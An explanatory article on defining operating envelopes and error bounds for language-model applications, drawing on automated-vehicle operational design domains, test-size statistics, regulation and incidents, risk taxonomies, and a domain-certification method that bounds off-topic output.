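# Operating envelopes for language models: stating where errors are bounded

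## What an operating envelope is and what it means to bound errors

An operating envelope is a stated set of conditions within which, according to the people responsible for a system, its error rate stays below a stated limit. Makers of automated vehicles routinely use a version called an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a manufacturer to identify one before it grants a deployment permit. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the envelope of one robotaxi fleet, which covers a mapped area of California on all road types, at all speed limits and hours, and in all rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. Regulators can also shrink an envelope. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans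 Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the DMV had barred the cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing their repeated entry into active construction zones.

A language model has no operational design domain (ODD). It accepts any text, including a question about tenancy law, half a poem or a spreadsheet pasted in by mistake. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) calls it "practically impossible" to construct an analogue of the ODD for foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, because that would take a systematic description of every possible input. It proposes testing the application built on the model instead. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) does propose ODDs for general-purpose models, but with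 a separate risk assessment for each intended use. This follows aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for vehicles in general. Despite this disagreement, both papers would assess a model in a particular use.

So it helps to have a particular use in hand. Suppose a home insurer runs an assistant on its website that tells policyholders what their insurance covers. The assistant is a language model that receives the customer's policy wording along with each question, and customers send it 10,000 questions a month. (The insurer is hypothetical, and so are all the figures about it.)

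### The claim

Call the envelope E. A bounded-error claim has the form

P(error | input in E) ≤ ε

and its makers hold it with a stated confidence. In words: of the requests that fall inside E, the system gets at most a share ε wrong, and the evidence for this has a stated strength. For the insurer, E might be questions in English, under 200 words long, about the current household policy, from customers with no open claim. The limit ε might be 0.1%, or one wrong answer in a thousand, and the confidence 95%.

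That line needs a written rule for what counts as an error, for example that an answer is wrong if it contradicts the policy wording or leaves out an exclusion that applies. It also needs to specify the mix of requests that the probability covers. Software engineers call this mix the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in real use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models and concludes that reliability depends on who is using the model and for what. A benchmark score, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, therefore cannot establish reliability for users who ask a different mix of questions.

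The limit and the confidence are also easy to confuse. The limit is how much risk the insurer will tolerate, while the confidence reflects how far a finite sample of tests might have misled the insurer. An insurer can therefore be 99% confident in a limit that allows a terrible error rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies trained by reinforcement learning, makes the same distinction.

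An error bound on E implies nothing about requests outside E. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), running a language-model agent outside its certified domain voids every guarantee further down the chain, even if the system could physically do the job. An envelope can also carry more than one guarantee. The "competence envelope" in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) is the region of operating conditions where a bound on the model's predictions and a bound on the faithfulness of its explanations both hold. Adding a guarantee can shrink such a region but cannot enlarge it.

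### No errors, few errors, little harm

People often slide between three different claims here.

The strongest bound on errors is zero, meaning that the model never errs on a given set of inputs, called an error-free region. One wrong answer refutes this claim, but establishing it requires either tests that cover every input or a proof about the program. Neither is realistic for free text. Limiting the set to easy questions doesn't obviously help, since models still get some questions wrong that nearly everyone finds trivial.

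A bounded error rate is weaker because it permits errors. If 8,000 of the insurer's monthly questions fall inside E and the true error rate is at the 0.1% limit, the insurer should expect about eight wrong answers a month. The chance of answering m independent questions without an error is (1 − p)^m, where p is the true error rate. At 0.1%, this is 37% for 1,000 questions and about 0.03% for 8,000. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider this chance of a failure-free run more practical than the failure probability, and they criticise earlier statistical work on language-model evaluation for estimating only the latter.

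A low ε does not by itself limit the harm a single mistake can do, so bounding harm is a separate matter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, and safe but unreliable if it fails often and harmlessly. Suppose the assistant tells one customer that the policy covers a stolen bicycle up to £500 when the figure is £750. It tells another that the house may stand empty for 60 days when the policy allows 30. The second customer goes away for six weeks, a pipe bursts, and the insurer refuses a £40,000 claim. Each counts as one error. The insurer could reduce the harm to customers without changing the error rate, for example by promising to honour whatever the assistant tells people, which would move the loss to the company.

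### Where to draw the line

There are three broad ways to draw E. The one closest to the automotive method uses input features, which are properties of a request that the insurer can check before the model runs, such as its topic, language and length, or which product the customer holds. The example above used this method. Rules based on input features are easy to state and audit, but they may not bound errors well, because the model can be much more likely to get one question wrong than another of the same length on the same topic.

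The insurer could instead use model signals, which come from the model or its outputs. These include the probabilities the model assigns to tokens (the word fragments it writes), the confidence it states, and the agreement between repeated answers. The insurer might put each question to the model five times and show the customer an answer only when all five agree. E is then no longer strictly a set of inputs, because whether a question falls inside also depends on how the model responds to it. A new version of the model therefore moves the boundary even if nobody edits the rule.

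The envelope E could also be defined by human-judged difficulty, meaning how hard people expect or find a task to be, as measured by ratings, failure rates or time taken. For example, E might be the questions that call-centre staff answer correctly after a week's training. Managers already assign work to new colleagues on roughly this basis. But something has to judge the difficulty of each question as it arrives, and questions that are easy for staff may not be easy for the model.

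Some questions will fall outside E however the insurer draws it. Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the request to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of requests that fall inside the envelope and get an answer, here 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%. An error rate means little without coverage, since an assistant that declines everything makes no errors. The fallback is what happens when the system leaves its envelope. For example, a robotaxi might stop safely, while the insurer's customer gets a chat with a human adviser.

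The bound normally applies to the average error rate over all requests in the envelope, so it may not hold for a subgroup of them. Suppose 2% of in-envelope questions concern flooding, and the assistant gets 4% of those wrong but makes no other errors. Its overall error rate is 0.02 × 4% = 0.08%, which is within the 0.1% limit, although the rate for flood questions is well above it. If a storm then raises the share of flood questions to 30%, the overall rate rises to 1.2%, twelve times the limit, even though neither the model nor E has changed. A difference between the mix of requests in testing and the mix in use is called a distribution shift.

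An assurance case has to bring all of this together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. In *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins asks developers of road vehicles to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The insurer would need counterparts to all three, including a dependable way to recognise questions outside E. The calculation that follows deals only with errors inside E.

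### How many clean tests

Suppose the insurer randomly samples n of the questions customers ask inside E, has experts mark the answers, and finds no errors. How high could the true error rate p still be?

If the rate is p, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. At any higher rate, a run this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. Setting the two equal gives

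(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Now ln(0.05) is about −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence n ≈ 3/p or, the other way round, p ≈ 3/n. This is the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report series of operations without a single complication, for n above 30. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate the same relation, in rounded form, for safety-critical software. The exact formula gives:

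| Error limit | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Meeting the insurer's limit of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 tests without an error. Making the limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many tests, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

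A single error among 3,000 tests raises the upper bound to about 0.16%. To support a bound of 0.1% while allowing for one error, the insurer would need roughly 4,740 tests, and it should settle on that plan before testing starts. It also needs a model whose true error rate is well below the limit. A model with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without an error.

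Strictly, 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance that the model meets the limit, although Ladkin and Littlewood, among others, describe it that way. Such a probability requires a prior, a view of the likely error rates before any testing. If the prior treats all error rates as equally likely, the number of clean tests needed hardly changes (2,994). Other priors give different results, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a set of priors and report the range of conclusions.

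### What the calculation assumes

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper partly because assessors kept meeting developers who wanted to calculate a reliability directly from their operating records. They warn that this generally doesn't work, because the conditions the mathematics depends on don't hold. Four of these conditions matter for the insurer.

The tests have to be a fair sample of use. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997) defines statistical testing as testing in which a random process produces cases with the same probabilities as actual use. Tidy, correctly spelled questions written by the insurer's own staff don't qualify. Ladkin and Littlewood also require the future mix of inputs to be identical to the tested one. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that is never used in the records. A new customer's equipment occasionally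 sends the combination that triggers this mode, and the software fails, though the inputs match the records in every other respect. No public assistant could meet this standard literally, since next month's customers won't ask exactly last month's questions. The insurer can sample from recent logs, but it then has to judge how far the bound applies to future questions.

Drawing the envelope after seeing the results can also spoil a good sample. In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) test software that estimates shoppers' ages. They set its threshold just above the highest age it assigns to any under-age person in the test set, so every under-age person in that set is classified correctly by construction. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold afterwards can make the software look more reliable than it is. An insurer that trimmed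 E until only error-free tests remained would have the same problem, and would need fresh tests for the trimmed version.

The second condition is that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 tests are really 30 questions in 100 wordings each, they may carry little more information than 30 tests, and the bound is then closer to 10% than to 0.1%. Answers within a conversation aren't independent either, because an early misunderstanding can spoil every later answer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, and say that long contexts and agents need different models. Ladkin and Littlewood's treatment of software with memory suggests a partial solution, which is to count everything between one reset and the next as a single input. The insurer would then need 3,000 whole conversations, and ε would be the bound on the share of conversations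 that contain an error.

The formula holds only if the experts marking the answers catch every error. A tired marker can easily miss a subtle omission in a fluent answer about an exclusion. If the experts notice only half of the wrong answers, 3,000 tests with no errors found support a limit of only 0.2%, and the insurer needs 6,000 to get back to 0.1%.

Finally, the whole system has to stay the same, not just the model. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. The insurer's assistant depends on the supplier's current model version, the instructions the insurer gives it, and whatever search tool fetches the policy wording, and any of these can change without the insurer noticing. Strictly, the insurer would need to run another 3,000 tests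 after each change.

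## How automated vehicles define, monitor and leave their operating domain

SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes J3016, the standard vocabulary of automated driving. J3016 defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. The definition contains no error rate, so an ODD supplies E in the insurer's claim, but ε has to come from another source.

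Two standards, the British Standards Institution's PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023), help developers fill in E by sorting the attributes of a domain into the same three groups. Scenery is whatever stays in place, such as the type of road, its lanes and surface, junctions, tunnels and roadworks. Environmental conditions are weather, lighting, particles in the air such as smoke or dust, and connectivity, meaning the communication and positioning signals that reach the vehicle. Dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own speed. For each attribute, the developer states which values the system can handle.

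Other lists divide operating conditions differently. Hawkins describes one from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which drew on more than 50 sources. Another, from a laboratory in Waterloo, gives animals their own category and splits atmospheric conditions into temperature, visibility, wind, cloud, precipitation and anything else that obscures the view. Hawkins warns that descriptions this detailed can grow too large to use, and advises starting coarsely and adding detail where it affects the vehicle. A team whose cameras struggle with low sun might describe the angle of the light in much more detail than the wind.

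### From switching on to stopping

UN Regulation 157 shows how a car uses such limits while it is moving. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods without driver input. According to United Nations treaty records, the regulation entered into force in January 2021. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments included in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) raised the maximum to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

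To switch the system on, the driver has to be in the seat, belted and available to take over. The car needs a working data recorder, a successful self-check and no fault that affects safe operation. The environment and infrastructure have to allow the system to operate, and the road must prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the system must, with few exceptions, immediately ask the driver to take over.

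The manufacturer declares a top speed within this domain based on how far ahead the sensors can detect objects, and the system lowers it on the road to suit the weather and the current state of the sensors. The system must also keep checking that its sensors still perform as declared. One way is to confirm that they have detected at least one object at or beyond the declared range since the car started.

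The domain also includes the driver, because the driver is the first fallback. The system may treat the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, a head movement or a touch on the controls, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, it must start a transition demand, the formal request to take over. It must also start the demand once the driver's seat has been empty for one second.

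A transition demand begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and the car's screens stop showing anything unrelated to driving. The signals must escalate within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started, though it may begin at once after a severe failure. It turns on its hazard lights, brakes gently and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. The system then switches off, and the driver can't reactivate it until the engine is next started.

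When the system has advance information about an event, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point, even if the driver never reacts. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and then needs about 160 more to stop at 4 m/s², the normal maximum deceleration for this manoeuvre. The demand must therefore start at least 520 metres before the exit, unless the car slows down earlier. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 200 metres.

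Unplanned events don't allow for this. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck, and for these the demand has to start when the system detects the event. Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h detects roadworks 300 metres ahead. It would reach them in about eight seconds, before the ten seconds are up. The regulation therefore requires the system to keep driving during the transition, and to stop for a blocked lane if necessary, so for a few seconds it may have to handle conditions outside its operating domain.

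Regulators have continued to adjust these limits. *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), listed as adopted by the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, allows ordinary lane changes only on roads where the car can judge how fast another vehicle is approaching and deal with it. This limit depends on the car's sensors as well as the road, so a map alone isn't enough to define it. The later *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the UN's wider regulation on automated driving.

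### The wider regulation in 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved that wider set of rules in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to enter into force in about a month. The process is slower for countries that approve vehicles under the 1958 treaty behind Regulation 157. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's parties six months to object to draft Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will enter into force around the end of January 2027. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, falls under a separate 1998 treaty whose members include the United States.

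Regulation 157 sets many of its requirements as speeds, distances and times. The new rules put more weight on the manufacturer's own argument that the vehicle is safe. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case (another name for an assurance case) as central to the draft. UN News reports that manufacturers also need an audited safety management system and credible test environments, and must monitor their vehicles after release. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human.

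The forum approved the regulation before settling basic questions about how a vehicle should leave its domain, and much is still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs summarises papers from an October 2026 meeting, including a British one on what a driving feature should do and record after a vehicle exits its ODD and stops. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, with a European road-safety group, want the car to keep control until a handover is complete, and to stop safely if the user does not engage in time. They also want the text to make clear that an early notice to get ready does not start the handover.

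NHTSA (2026) sought public comment on the draft global rules to help form the U.S. government's position. It is separately updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments on it until July 2027.

### Two episodes at the edge

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across a large part of the city. According to an account Waymo published three days later, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sent a request to a remote worker to confirm its reading of the junction before it moved. With so many lights out, the requests piled up, some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and had its cars pull over before returning them to depots in batches.

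The cars had detected the condition, and Waymo had designed them to handle it, but they all relied on a shared resource, which was the weak point. A test of one car at a dark junction would have gone well, however often it was repeated, because no queue would have formed. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and would improve its emergency procedures. Regulators may respond too. Another British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs raises possible requirements for how a vehicle should perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

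Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) differs in that the driver remains responsible throughout. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into the system, covering about 2.4 million vehicles, after identifying four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of reduced visibility with the system on. Visibility was reduced by conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA wanted to know whether the system could detect such conditions and respond appropriately.

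In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall, and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles. It found that in the crashes it reviewed, the software either didn't detect that common conditions had impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla has worked on an update to the detection software.

The Tesla case is more worrying than the Waymo case for anyone hoping to rely on an envelope. Waymo's cars at least detected that something was unusual. In the Tesla crashes, the limit was poor visibility, and the system had to detect it with cameras that were already degraded by it, so a driver who relies on such a system to warn of its limits gets the least warning when visibility is poor and the warning is most needed.

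### Failures inside the domain

Staying inside the domain would not have made either system error-free, and nobody in the industry designs to that standard. Regulation 157 itself allows for some crashes. When another car cuts in, an automated car has to avoid a collision only if the time to collision at that moment is more than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the speed at which the two cars are closing. At a closing speed of 36 km/h, or 10 m/s, this comes to about 1.2 seconds. The other car must also have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. For sharper cut-ins the regulation recognises that the system may not fully succeed in minimising the risk, and requires it not to switch itself off. It also includes a test with a pedestrian crossing the carriageway, although the permitted roads bar pedestrians. Someone can always walk onto a motorway, whatever the domain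 says.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera that mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and provide evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists what the case must address, but sets no pass mark for driving performance. Under both standards, some risk remains inside the ODD, and the developer must argue that it is acceptable.

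Failures inside a declared domain occur in practice. In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum gave the same road images to three versions of the steering software in openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai. They counted an image as a failure if any two versions differed by more than 45 degrees, and as a pass if all three agreed to within one degree. They drew 250 failures and 250 passes from each of three image collections and checked by hand which images fell inside openpilot's published operational design domain. In the two collections from comma.ai, 31% and 26% of the failures fell inside it.

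The researchers deliberately drew equal numbers of failures and passes, so these figures are not failure rates. A large disagreement also shows only that at least one version was wrong, possibly an old one. The ODD still separated harder conditions from easier ones, although many failures occurred inside it. Calculated from their counts, the odds that an image was a failure rather than a pass were about 7 times higher outside the ODD than inside it in one comma.ai collection, and about 22 times higher in the other.

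How should a developer test a system that is bound to fail sometimes? The zero-failure calculation for the insurer has an awkward feature, which is that a good system often fails it. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses a formula that allows for failures. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the lower rate that the developer expects. Let α be the chance of rejecting a system that really is as good as p, and β the chance of accepting one whose failure rate is p₀. The number of tests needed is then

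n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

where each z is a value from the normal distribution, 1.645 when α or β is 5%. For a limit of 0.1%, an expected rate of half that, and a 5% chance of each mistake, n is about 31,500. That is ten times the 3,000 clean tests in the earlier calculation. In return, a system with half the permitted failure rate passes about 95% of the time, compared with 22% before.

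Wiesbrock's main application is trains, where a requirement might be to detect a person on the track with a sensitivity of 99.9999%. By the same formula, showing this takes about 31.5 million tests, so he recommends combining the method with simulated tests. An average can also hide a higher error rate in a subgroup, as it did with the insurer's flood questions. In his example, a system that almost never misses light-skinned people can meet an average limit of one miss in 100 million even if it misses dark-skinned people at twice that rate. He concludes that the developer has to run enough tests on each group to show that the limit holds for it.

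### Can a domain be complete?

All this assumes that the developer has listed the right conditions. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, has long doubted that the usual lists are enough. In 2019 he and Frank Fratrik proposed a longer one. According to Hawkins's summary, it adds conditions such as local traffic law and social norms, means of communication, how current the vehicle's map data is, and how often rare things occur, such as toll booths and police traffic stops. A vehicle might meet every condition on a list of weather and road types and still encounter a police officer directing it onto the wrong side of the road.

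A longer list doesn't remove Koopman's deeper worry, described in his 2018 paper *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, about surprises that are individually very rare but collectively common. Suppose a fleet meets a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 kilometres. If there are ten equally likely kinds, then after ten million kilometres the developer has almost certainly seen all of them and can fix them. If there are 100,000 equally likely kinds, the same distance produces about 100 surprises, nearly all different, and fixing every one removes about 0.1% of the problem. The test records would look much the same at first in both cases.

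Koopman has also argued that vehicles will sometimes be forced out of their ODD, for example when the weather suddenly worsens. A developer's safety argument therefore has to cover these departures and what happens outside the ODD.

People have responded in several ways, without claiming that the list can be finished. Hawkins accepts that no published taxonomy is guaranteed to be complete, and says developers have to judge each description case by case and extend it as they gain experience on the road. In conditions that Regulation 157 doesn't specify, it requires the system to minimise risks at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. This gives the manufacturer a standard for unforeseen cases, but no way to test them.

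Wiesbrock partly addresses the problem of frequencies by dividing a domain into classes and giving each a probability, so that testers can draw cases in realistic proportions. His introductory example is software that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% in a test with mostly cats and 86% in one with mostly dogs, but 90.7% when weighted by the numbers of cats and dogs in Germany. He says that in his experiments even a rough model of the proportions did much better than testing combinations evenly. However, testers can't assign a probability to a class that nobody has thought of, so the problem of the heavy tail remains.

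Regulators have adopted monitoring after release more fully than the other replies. It can include measures that show a fleet's risk is rising before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested such measures on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The best, based on the distance to the vehicle in front, scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These measures don't help much with Koopman's heavy tail, because a surprise that occurs once in ten billion kilometres is too rare to show a trend. The replies make a limited claim about a domain more credible, but they don't answer his objection.

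### What the method relies on

The automotive method assumes that developers can measure the attributes that matter, that similar conditions produce similar behaviour, that the vehicle gets some warning before it leaves its domain, and that a safe fallback exists.

Measurement is harder than it appears in the standards. When Hildebrandt and colleagues compared the published ODDs of ten commercial systems, they found that General Motors excluded "rain" and comma.ai "heavy rain", while Tesla used one term for some features and the other for Full Self-Driving. Several ODDs excluded "sharp" curves without saying how sharp, although curvature is easy to measure. The researchers disagreed about which images were inside openpilot's ODD, and had to agree on rules and review all the images again. One image showed a hiking trail, which broke none of the written conditions, though the company clearly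 never meant the system to drive there. An insurer can count the words in a customer's question, but would find it much harder to measure whether the question is ambiguous.

A finite number of tests can cover a continuous range only if the car behaves similarly in nearby conditions. A car that brakes safely in light rain at 80 km/h and at 90 km/h will probably do so at 85. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the domain into smaller classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, though he admits that developers can hardly ever do this systematically. Stopping distances change smoothly with speed and grip, but there is no such assurance for the software that recognises objects. To rely on tests in the same way, the insurer would have to assume that its assistant does about equally well on two flood questions that differ by one word.

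Warning a system before it leaves its domain requires time as well as detection. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* considers a car following another when it starts to rain and the gap between them becomes unsafe. Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h and the rear one takes half a second to react. If the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road and the front one at 8, the rear car needs a gap of about 30 metres. If rain reduces those figures to 4 and 6, it needs about 46. Driving 10 km/h slower than the car in front opens up the extra 16 metres in about six seconds, during which the rear car is inside its domain but too close. Fraunhofer's approach sets thresholds for the remaining braking capacity and for the time needed to become safe again, and stops the car if it can't meet them. A question to the insurer's assistant arrives all at once, without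 advance warning, but the assistant doesn't have to answer within a second, so the insurer can run its checks first.

The fallback has to be safe under the conditions that trigger it. A single car that stops with its hazard lights on is usually a minor nuisance, but in San Francisco many cars waited at once on streets that the power cut had already clogged. The insurer's fallback, a chat with a human adviser, could also be overloaded. If a storm leads customers to ask thousands of flood questions outside the envelope on the same night, they will all be waiting for the same few advisers.

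## Limiting a chatbot by use and topic

Weather and road types don't apply to a chatbot, so its operational design domain (ODD) needs different categories. Heidy Khlaaf proposed a set in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which the security company Trail of Bits first published in March 2023. She objected that most audits assessed a model's general properties without specifying its intended use. She considered such an assessment intractable because a model has so many possible uses, each with its own risks.

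Khlaaf's comparison with the certification of aircraft designs concerns the order of work. She thinks it would be unproductive to assume that developers must learn to evaluate a model on every conceivable task before anyone can assess it for one. Her taxonomy therefore begins with the application and adds four categories. The last column shows how the home insurer might fill them in.

| Category | Examples from the taxonomy | The insurer's assistant |
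| --- | --- | --- |
| Application or domain | health, law, finance, education | finance |
| Users and agents | end users, people described in the data, data labellers | policyholders |
| Vector (the part of the system where a hazard arises or spreads) | sensors, training data, source code, interfaces | input data, including the policy wording |
| Protected characteristics | age, disability, language, race | language |
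| Assets | data, computing power, money, staff | money |

The second category includes nine roles for a "human in the loop", because Khlaaf thinks developers often cite such a person as a safeguard without explaining what that person is supposed to do.

An assessor picks an application, works through combinations of the categories and enters each hazard as a row in a table, listing its source, its trigger, the relevant entry from each category and the possible effects. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the training data for a skin-cancer classifier doesn't properly represent some groups. The trigger is its use on non-white skin, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. Another row covers a data labeller who is distressed by reading hateful text about their gender identity, which can happen before the model has any users. For the insurer, a row might describe a customer who writes in a second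 language and loses a claim because the assistant misreads the question.

Each row also gets a risk index, which combines a number for severity with a letter for frequency. The template in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* rates the skin-cancer hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable. The assessor then recommends mitigations, rates the hazard again, and repeats this until no undesirable risk remains.

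Khlaaf's framework describes an envelope without bounding the errors inside it. She leaves the likelihood of a hazard, which the B stands for, outside the scope of her paper. She calls it an open problem, because the design of a model determines how it learns but not what it learns. In one illustration, the label "occasional" covers everything from one in a thousand to one in ten. An assistant with an error rate just over the insurer's 0.1% limit would therefore get the same letter as one with a rate nearly a hundred times higher.

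A running system also can't enforce limits based on most of these categories, because training data isn't a property of a customer's question and a chatbot usually can't tell a user's age or religion from the question. The categories are more useful to people looking for hazards before release.

The comparison with aircraft is weakest here because a language model, unlike an airliner, can take on a different function when a user asks. An assistant approved for insurance questions runs on a model that can also write a poem or explain tax law, so it needs something to keep it to the approved use. Mock and colleagues give the example of a cake recipe sent to a chatbot that troubleshoots internet connections. The application is the easiest of Khlaaf's five categories to check when a request arrives, and the simplest check is by topic.

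### A bound on off-topic answers

Developers can train a health-advice chatbot to refuse requests for help with tax fraud, or filter its inputs and outputs. But the evidence for such guardrails comes from tests against known attacks, and people keep finding new ones. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) seek a guarantee, which they call domain certification, that holds whatever the user types.

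The deployer first decides which outputs to forbid. Off-topic text should be forbidden if someone would want to extract it or if it could hurt anybody. Instructions for tax fraud meet both conditions. A love poem might also need to be forbidden, because requests for poetry could use up the deployer's computing budget. The sentence "The sky is blue" repeated three times probably meets neither condition.

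Their algorithm, VALID, uses two models. L is a large general-purpose model. G, the guide model, is much smaller, and the developer trains it from scratch on text from the permitted topic and nothing else. When a prompt x arrives, L writes an answer y that is N tokens long. Let L(y|x) be the probability that L writes exactly this answer to this prompt, and G(y) the probability that G assigns to the same answer without the prompt. The system shows the answer only if

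log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN

where k is a threshold that the developer sets. If the answer fails this test, L writes another one, up to T times in all, and then the system abstains.

The test rejects text that is much more likely under L than under G. In an example from Emde and colleagues, L gives every token a probability of 0.1, while G gives each token 0.05 if the text is on topic and 0.01 if it isn't. The ratio per token is 2 for on-topic text and 10 for off-topic text. Setting k = 2 allows a ratio of up to 4 per token, so the test accepts the on-topic text and rejects the off-topic text. The ratios multiply across tokens, so the limit for a whole answer has to grow with its length.

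The guarantee follows from the test. On any one try, the system can output y only if L writes it and it passes. Passing means that L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so the chance of outputting y on that try can't be higher than this either. A second or third try happens only if the earlier ones failed, which can't raise the chance for that try. Adding up the T tries gives

P(system outputs y, given x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

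The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt, including attacks not yet invented. With the numbers above and a single try, a ten-token off-topic answer has a bound of 0.04¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. An attacker who makes L more likely to write that answer also raises the ratio, so the system rejects the answer.

This result is strong for one exact piece of text but much weaker for a topic. Emde and colleagues can't add up the bounds for all forbidden texts, because there are far too many to list, so they report the worst bound in a finite collection of off-topic answers. They suggest that a deployer who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year should aim for a bound of about 10⁻⁹. That works if only one possible response is forbidden. If a thousand are forbidden, each with a bound of 10⁻⁹, the guarantee allows up to about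 300 forbidden responses a year in total. Tax-fraud advice has far more than a thousand possible wordings, so a tiny bound on each wording doesn't prove that such advice is rare.

The researchers tested VALID on three topics: Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical question-answering. For Shakespeare, the off-topic texts included film reviews and an old Bible, which they added because its language is similar to that of the plays. For computing news, they used the same off-topic texts and posts from other newsgroups. For medicine, they used a general set of questions and answers. With the threshold set to reject 10% of on-topic answers, 95% of the off-topic texts had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ on all three topics. In the medical test, the bound on a typical off-topic answer was about 10²⁴ times lower than the probability L gave it under an ordinary prompt. The reduction was larger for the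 other two topics.

Those answers came from existing datasets. When L wrote the answers itself, the medical results were weaker. With the same 10% of on-topic answers rejected, the bound was looser than L's own probability for at least a tenth of the answers, so under the formula the system would have shown them.

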